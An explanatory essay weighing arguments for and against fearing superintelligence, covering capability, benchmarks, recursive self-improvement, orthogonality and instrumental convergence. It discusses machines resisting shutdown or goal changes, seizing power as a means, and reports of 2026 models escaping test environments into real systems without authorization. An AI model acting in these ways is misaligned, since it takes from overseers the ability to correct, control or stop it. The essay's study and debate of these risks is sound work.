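# Should we fear superintelligence? The arguments for and against, and whether a machine can do more than it is given control over

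## What superintelligence means and how the argument for fearing it runs

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No company has announced one. People have argued since the first computers about what would happen if someone built one. Their predictions range from a century of technical progress in ten years to the death of everyone on Earth. Risk advocates think superintelligence is a serious reason for fear, while skeptics think that it isn't or that the fear is poorly justified.

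In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be well beyond AGI, and they suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

### Capability, power and granted control

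In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) uses "intelligence" to mean complex behaviour that helps a system reach goals. The word implies nothing here about an inner life, and Rendall and colleagues add that an AI could threaten people without having any subjective experience. A plainer term is "capability", meaning how well a system can solve problems and reach goals with the means it has.

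Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on means and on other people as well as on capability. A brilliant strategist in a locked cell is very capable but has hardly any power. Granted control is the set of tools, permissions and machinery that people have deliberately given an AI system, such as a web browser, a password, a budget or a robot arm. Much of the dispute is about how capability, power and granted control relate. Some skeptics think an AI's power is limited to the control it has been granted, while people who fear superintelligence think a sufficiently capable AI can use a little control to gain a lot more.

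Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. A system that faithfully serves a tyrant meets only the first part of that definition. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) would limit the term to extinction, because that is what people in the AI debate mostly talk about. The wider sense is useful because it also covers a future in which humans live on indefinitely with no say over what happens to them, which people who warn about AI risk fear too.

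### How developers make today's systems

The current alarm is about language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers) repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The resulting system can continue almost any text but is not reliably useful, so developers train it further. They first train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, people or programs score the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores.

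Developers turn such a model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. An agent can work this way for many steps without a person approving each one.

No one writes the system's goals by hand. Rendall and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does and largely leaves open why it does it, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Those goals might lead to different behaviour in situations that the training never included.

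### The four steps

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes by which AI might cause extinction. One runs through accidents and through misuse by people, for instance someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon. The other runs through AI systems that pursue goals of their own against human interests, and this is what people usually have in mind when they say they fear superintelligence. The argument for it has four steps:

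1. Machines can come to exceed human capability by far.
2. Their goals may conflict with ours.
3. They could get enough power to prevail in such a conflict.
4. We would fail to prevent it.

The claim about capability draws on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. If this happened quickly, people would have little time to react. But the claim would still hold if AI took forty years to surpass us.

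The claim about goals does not assume that the machine is malicious. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that, so even his food turned to gold. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared humanity to ants on land that an engineer with nothing against ants is about to flood for a hydroelectric dam. Risk advocates add the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so we cannot infer what a machine is trying to do from how intelligent it is.

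The idea of instrumental convergence supports the claim about power. Agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive and gain resources, because they need both to achieve almost anything. The last step uses the same reasoning. A machine that expects its makers to switch it off or rewrite its goals has a reason to stop them, whatever those goals are. People would have to notice the problem in time and act on it, possibly while racing a rival company or country. According to Rendall and colleagues, experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned system before it was in charge.

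Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how humanity might survive, and each survival story makes one premise false. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, the systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Because the first premise is already about power, the argument passes quickly over whether an intelligent system would have the power to act. Some skeptics dispute exactly that, which is a reason to treat capability and power as separate steps.

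### Which objection attacks which step

The conclusion needs all four steps, so a skeptic has to refute only one. The chance that all four hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. For example, someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% a step, the figure drops to about 6%.

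People who fear superintelligence have fair answers to this. A step can still happen after its odds are lowered, and a 6% chance that humanity ends would be horrifying. The steps also depend on one another, because the further a machine exceeds us, the easier it is to believe that it could gain power and escape prevention. The four steps need to hold for only one system on one occasion, whereas a skeptic's objection has to hold for every system that anyone builds. Even if one of the steps fails, the danger of people misusing AI remains as great as before.

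Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who argues that the risk is serious, lists many of the standard objections in order to rebut them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019). Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, disputed the claim about capability. He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker disputed the claim about goals. LeCun saw no reason for a machine to have an instinct of self-preservation unless people built one in, and Pinker thought that stories of machine takeover project the psychology of the alpha male onto intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, also disputes the claim about goals, because she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system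 would fail to care about human values. Value inheritance is a similar view, that machines will adopt our values because we build and teach them.

Skeptics dispute the claim about power by saying that a machine can do only what people let it control. They also dispute the claim that we would fail to prevent disaster, pointing to testing, supervision and the off switch. Russell calls "we can always just switch it off" perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Pinker has also cited the safety culture of advanced societies as a safeguard.

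A few popular objections don't dispute any of the four steps. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, which is a point about timing. Another objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI does now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. They found no evidence for one of its premises, that such talk has driven hype and investment, and think the success of ChatGPT explains the investment better. But even if the Distraction Argument were entirely right, all four steps could still be true.

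### From Turing to Yudkowsky and Soares

The fear is older than the computer. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) classification of the harms AI could do to whole societies, traces it to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920.

Alan Turing brought the fear of intelligent machines into computer science. In his lecture *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on BBC Radio on 15 May 1951, he remarked that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than its makers. Even if people kept such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the species ought to feel humbled. The off switch was therefore part of the debate from the start, though Russell notes that Turing did not put much faith in it. In another radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), Turing said that we should expect the machines to take control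 at some stage, much as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener added the worry about goals, warning that it would be hard to make sure that the purpose people put into a machine was the purpose they really had.

The argument's central step comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Turing's code-breaking team during the war. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, these could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's often-quoted conclusion is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it is "docile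 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, also expected machines to overtake us, but welcomed them as humanity's heirs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro had developed in 2008. Most later versions of the argument descend from that book. Bostrom wrote it before the age of large language models, when it was natural to picture programmers specifying the wrong objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the argument for current technology in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers now grow their systems by training, that nobody knows how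 to grow one with the goals its makers want, and that building a superintelligence would therefore kill everyone.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer both companies had already disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without authorization.

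The value of Coxon's testimony depends on some details that the headlines left unclear. According to Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, he had spent three years in the industry but only four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it less likely that he was trying to raise the company's value, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what a race would push the company to do later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interprets him as saying that the safety work at both companies is real but inadequate given the pressure around it. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe, but it provides no evidence that anyone is concealing a disaster.

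The reply from Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, arguably matters more. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A backlash also followed, in which accounts on X accused the people giving warnings of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, blames industry insiders and political groups for much of the backlash, but he takes part in the dispute on the side of those giving warnings.

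Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, two well-known writers who agree about most other things, joined this debate on opposite sides. Pinker had doubted AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 in which one ending has a superintelligent AI exterminate humanity. The two had already disagreed in June 2022 about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that Pinker's side was more struck by the blunders of GPT-3, the leading model at the time, and Alexander's side by its abilities.

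On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine *Quillette*, where he called formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any offence, stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, and set out four arguments against them. On 6 October Alexander answered the four arguments in order in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), then criticized Pinker's public writing on the subject as dishonorable. Pinker replied on 23 November with the much longer *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

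Four days later, the writer Hollis Robbins judged the exchange in the voice of Ayn Rand. Though satirical, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) makes the serious point that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned, and that they disagree about the nature of the machine. They disagree so widely that Alexander puts the odds of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, while Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points."

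## Whether machine intelligence can far exceed ours, and what that would buy

Pinker and Alexander disagree first about what "intelligence" means. In the passage Alexander was answering, Pinker complained that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and then clever people to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The second claim could be true even if the first is false.

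### One quantity or many devices

Pinker already held this view in 2018, when he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now*. He meant software modules, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People come equipped to find food, win friends and bring up children. A computer may have a few of the same modules and others that no human has, such as one for simulating the climate. The AI of 2018 looked much like that. Pinker described a captioning program that labelled an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and game-playing programs that failed when the scoring rules changed slightly.

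Pinker made the argument more exactly in Scott Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), where the two exchanged essays. Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to keep making "better and better gadgets", but not to produce an all-powerful superintelligence.

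The definition is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. One system can be good at reaching many goals in many environments, which is all most people mean by general intelligence. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson made this point with computers. A general-purpose computer can play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult sums, but a skeptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anyone would expect one device to do all of these, as if a single "superpower" lay behind such different abilities.

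In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his *AI 2027* colleagues borrow a joke from a 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. The joke is that size, like intelligence, is not well defined. Whether a forty-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether we go by height, weight or volume. Yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. The comparison rebuts the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, but it leaves open whether engineers can build such a machine.

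In his open letter, Alexander skips the definitions. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point the series will pass us. He also reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had caught GPT-2 and GPT-3 failing to add one trophy to two trophies, and Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making such blunders. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

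This is a little unfair to Pinker, whose answer in 2022 was "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He added that even a GPT without the blunders would not show that AGI was near. Still, his theory led him to wrong predictions more than once, and each time he expected too little.

### What a general factor shows

Alexander also used Pinker's own writing against him. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this pattern in a number, *g*, a weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of human differences. Alexander writes that researchers have also found something like *g* in rats and primates, and that comparisons across species confirm that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that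 translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Pinker had answered this in his 2022 exchange with Aaronson by comparing *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, so an overall rating makes sense, but nobody could learn from it how engines work, or design a supercar by imagining a higher rating. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

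Several researchers have run the psychologists' analysis on AI models, with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in place of IQ tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation among the 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In humans the figure is typically 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). On these tests, a single general factor therefore accounts for more of the differences between AI models than it usually does between people.

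That is partly an accident of how the models came about. Krakauer points out that they are not a random sample, as the people in a psychology study might be. Later models are better than early ones at everything. The models also learn from much the same internet text, and companies tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Zhu found that release date alone explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the time trend, that factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the generality remained.

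Other results favour Pinker. Zhu could usually predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark a little better from several factors than from one overall index, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Krakauer found that the leading component's share fell from 92% to 64% when models that reason at length arrived in late 2024. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, which he says are too few to confirm a second factor.

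Pinker is right that *g* is a summary and not a mechanism, but Alexander's argument requires only that the abilities of AI models keep rising together, for whatever reason. So far they mostly have, though factor analysis can't show whether abilities that nobody tests are rising too.

### Whether the human level is a ceiling

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he says no one has a good argument for where, and in particular for thinking it will level off just short of human intelligence. Biology gives his view some support. Aaronson notes that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and limited energy all constrained the size of the human brain, and that nothing in our ancestors' lives rewarded a talent for algebraic number theory. It is therefore unlikely that evolution stopped at the physical maximum.

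The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who mocks the fear of superintelligence, sets out the same premise in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Before the industrial age, you might have thought that nothing could run faster than a cheetah. Evolution could not produce a motorcycle directly, but it produced people, who built one. Cegłowski leaves open whether the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as we are or sixty thousand times as smart.

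Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who think of AI as a "normal technology", offer a more careful argument for a limit on how far AI can surpass us. They accept that computers are far better than us at chess. But they think that in many real-world tasks, much of the error comes from chance, which nobody can remove, and skilled people already do nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outdo trained teams at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

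AI Futures Project replies that the best known human performance has kept improving. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits had reached the limit of political forecasting. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and later teams of superforecasters with software did better still. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left for improvement. That concession matters because a superintelligence that could barely out-forecast a good human team would be a much less formidable opponent than the one in most stories.

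Even if intelligence has no upper limit, we would still need a way to build machines far smarter than we are. Two days after Coxon's resignation, the computer scientist Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine, or even knows whether one is possible. He thinks we are "many, many key technical innovations away" and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He adds that many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars through crowded cities, have very little to do with language models. That fits Pinker's picture of separate gadgets rather well.

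Newport is right that no blueprint exists, but developers had no blueprint for the abilities of today's models either. They train a network and then find out what it can do. Lack of understanding is therefore weak evidence that something won't happen, and no reason to expect it to be safe. Current results are directly relevant to his prediction that scaling won't be enough.

### Proofs, paid projects and office work

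Robbins asked of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?" By the end of 2026, one answer was mathematics. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

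VP ≠ VNP is about two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, and the determinant is quick to calculate even for a large grid. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually outgrows any fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies supplied versions of the proofs that a computer program can check line by line. This is original work at the top of a hard field, and in 2022 few people on either side of the argument expected it so soon.

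The exam results look much the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Pinker's 2018 claim that AI programs had little ability to leap to problems they were not set up to solve was fair at the time but no longer holds.

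*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with Newport's confidence that this line of research will not come near human ability, although the best model still failed on most of the projects.

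GPT-6 Astra's own scores are very uneven:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of new games by playing them | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer as a user would | 72.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects to a professional standard | about 21% |

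The first three scores come from OpenAI and the last from Anthropic. The percentages aren't on the same scale, so it is more useful to consider how people would do on the same tasks. Hardly anyone alive could do the mathematics, whereas ordinary professionals finish the freelance projects for a fee, so a person with this profile would be very unusual.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the group reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks,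 but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the group's own tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. If intelligence were one quantity and benchmarks measured it well, two models about level on the index should not differ this much on these tasks.

Epoch's test is small, and its staff set the tasks and the standard. Two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. But the failures were in judging what matters, a skill that scientists and strategists need constantly and that benchmarks with a single right answer rarely test.

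In these results, abilities rise together over time, as Alexander says, but are very uneven at any given moment, as Pinker would expect. This unevenness offers little protection, because a machine doesn't have to beat us at everything to be dangerous, and the gaps may not last long if the weakest abilities go from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year.

### Machines that improve machines

Whether AI's current limits last depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In AI research, someone has an idea for a better training method, writes the code, runs the experiment on expensive chips, studies the results and keeps what worked. AI systems already do some of this. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees GPT-6 Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted. AI Futures Project expects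 a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce models that make today's estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant.

Whether an intelligence explosion can happen depends on whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it. Newport calls the idea an old trope that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. It does date back to Good's 1965 paper, but its age doesn't make it false.

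Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first new generation takes 12 months to develop. If every generation needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the next takes nine months, the one after that takes less than seven, and the pace keeps rising. If every generation needs three times as much research, the next takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27. The machines improve themselves in both cases, but only the first leads to an intelligence explosion.

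In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the second case is more likely. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, because he thinks it depends on growth that nobody has given good reason to expect. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The density of transistors on chips doubled every two years or so for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that each doubling had come to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, such as in the ratings of chess programs.

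Thorstad's evidence comes mostly from fields in which humans did the research. The number of trained people grows slowly, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow. This weakens the historical comparison but doesn't overturn it, because ideas also get harder for the copies to find, and the copies need chips both to run and to do experiments.

Pinker's 2018 article quotes the technologist Ramez Naam on how manufacturing would slow an AI that tried to improve its own chips. Naam asks the reader to imagine being a superintelligent AI that designs a faster microprocessor for itself in an instant. The AI would then need to have the chip manufactured. That takes a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world, and a factory with airlocks and highly specialized equipment, which somebody has to spend years building and testing.

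A good answer to Naam is that new chips are only one way to improve AI. A better training method can run on the chips a company already owns, so software can improve without a new factory, though it still has to wait for training runs. Suppose that thinking and coding take up 80% of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other 20%. If AI did all the thinking and coding instantly, the project would go five times as fast. More intelligence could then speed it up only by reducing the number of experiments needed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Under these assumptions, it rules out an overnight explosion, but a fivefold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into two.

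The AI Futures Project expects growth to be continuous but to get very steep, and says its forecast doesn't depend on anything sudden. Its members compare this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but dangerous to ski down.

Evidence from inside a leading company is still thin. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement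 a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

The two statements are less than eight weeks apart. Both could be true, because DeepMind released more models in between, and AI can contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before. But the October report deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes measurements for the later period, because it is based on an index and counts of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and has products to promote. Even if his statement is accurate, it describes AI that helps people build better AI. An intelligence explosion would require that help to compound faster than the work gets harder, and nobody has shown that it does.

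### What faster thinking can't replace

Pinker's point about experiments was clearest in an argument about Einstein. To show that "superintelligence" means something, Aaronson imagined a computer simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If sped-up copies of other great scientists and artists were added, Aaronson thought, there would soon be little intellectual work left for the original humans.

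Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speedup hardly helps. If every extra feature doubles the number of candidate theories, a searcher who works a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more features, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. Aaronson has the stronger argument on this point. He called Pinker's reply a switcheroo, because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless theories and gains the extra speed as well.

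But Pinker also said that science advances by empirical discovery and not by "deduction from a silicon armchair". People still have to build the particle accelerators and run the clinical trials, and physical processes limit how fast the data come in, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would speed up science by less than that. Aaronson had already partly conceded this, since his Einstein has to wait what feels to him like an excruciatingly long time for human physicists to do the experiments he proposes.

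The proofs of 2026 aren't evidence against Pinker here, because mathematics is the one science that people can do by reasoning alone, and a program can check a proof in minutes. A drug that is supposed to slow a disease over five years takes about five years to test, however clever its inventor. Better simulations could rule out bad candidates sooner, but someone has to check the simulations against real patients first.

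AI Futures Project replies that the amount of data a learner needs isn't fixed. Engineers needed more than two decades of feedback to get self-driving cars on the road, whereas some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. An AI that learned at least as efficiently as a teenager would learn much more from the same experiments. ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day, from which an efficient learner might learn a lot about people. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks today's pace of learning can't improve, but it doesn't address the five years in the drug trial.

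Some things would stay hard to predict even for someone with a perfect theory. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size, then halving the starting error extends the forecast by only two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about 20 days, since ten halvings reduce the error by a factor of 1,024. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40.

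Real weather may be even harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, so that past a certain date better measurements might not help. Nobody knows a doubling time for errors about elections, markets or wars, but small accidents can change their outcomes too. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so we can dismiss stories in which a machine predicts decades of human history.

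But an agent that can act doesn't need to see nearly that far ahead. A driver can't predict where the other cars will be in ten minutes, but gets home by checking the road every second and steering. In the weather example, someone who takes new measurements every morning and plans only for the next day faces an error that has grown by about 40%, rather than a thousandfold. Chess programs win without knowing what their opponents will do, because they can respond to each move. People competing against a machine face the same chaos, usually with worse measurements and slower reactions.

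Foresight matters most when there is no second try. If a machine expected its makers to shut it down after one failed plot, it couldn't count on learning from the failure, and it would have to guess how thousands of people would react to something none of them had seen before. It would need less foresight if it advanced by small steps, each useful to somebody, because it could correct its mistakes as it went.

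## Whether an intelligent machine would seek power

A machine would plot against its makers only if it had a reason to, and Pinker thinks nobody has supplied one. In Popular Science he compared the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. Eagles hunt because they need to eat, and flying better would not give a plane that need.

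Pinker argues that people confuse intelligence with motivation, when "being smart is not the same as wanting something." The two go together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped our brains and combined reasoning with a drive to beat rivals and hoard resources. An engineer could just as easily build something like the shmoos, the blobs in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

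Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, traces this distinction to the founders of computing. Turing explained reasoning as computation. Wiener explained purpose as control, in which a system compares the state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat has a purpose in this sense, though it can hardly reason. The rest of the argument depends only on machines having goals in this limited sense.

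### What Pinker and Bostrom agree on

People who fear superintelligence also separate intelligence from final goals, the ones that an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in a 2012 paper. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) illustrates the idea with chess computers, which all have the same goal but vary enormously in strength. Bostrom's own examples include a superintelligence that wants only to count grains of sand, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

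Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect malice from an intelligent machine, and Bostrom concludes that we have no reason to expect kindness. Both conclusions follow from the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly criticizes people who defend this modest claim and then argue as if they had shown that hostile goals were likely. Getting from "a machine could have any goal" to "a machine would probably seek power" requires another premise, and Pinker and Bostrom disagree about that premise.

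### Power as a means

The missing premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal would find some of the same things useful. Russell's example is that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Omohundro wrote of "basic drives" that such agents would share, and Bostrom later gave the idea its present name. Bostrom lists five things an agent would find useful: staying in operation, keeping its present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

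Pinker's point about Darwin doesn't answer this argument. Natural selection explains why some people enjoy power for its own sake, whereas instrumental convergence is about seeking power as a means to other goals. Even a shmoo that wants to feed people has a reason to stay alive until it can feed them, and to stop anyone who tries to prevent that.

*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, compares a goal-directed AI to the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish hates no one, but it captures pieces and narrows its opponent's options because that helps it win. The statement argues that an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill would likewise treat a person in its way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall. It would also treat a person who tried to switch it off or give it a different goal as an obstacle.

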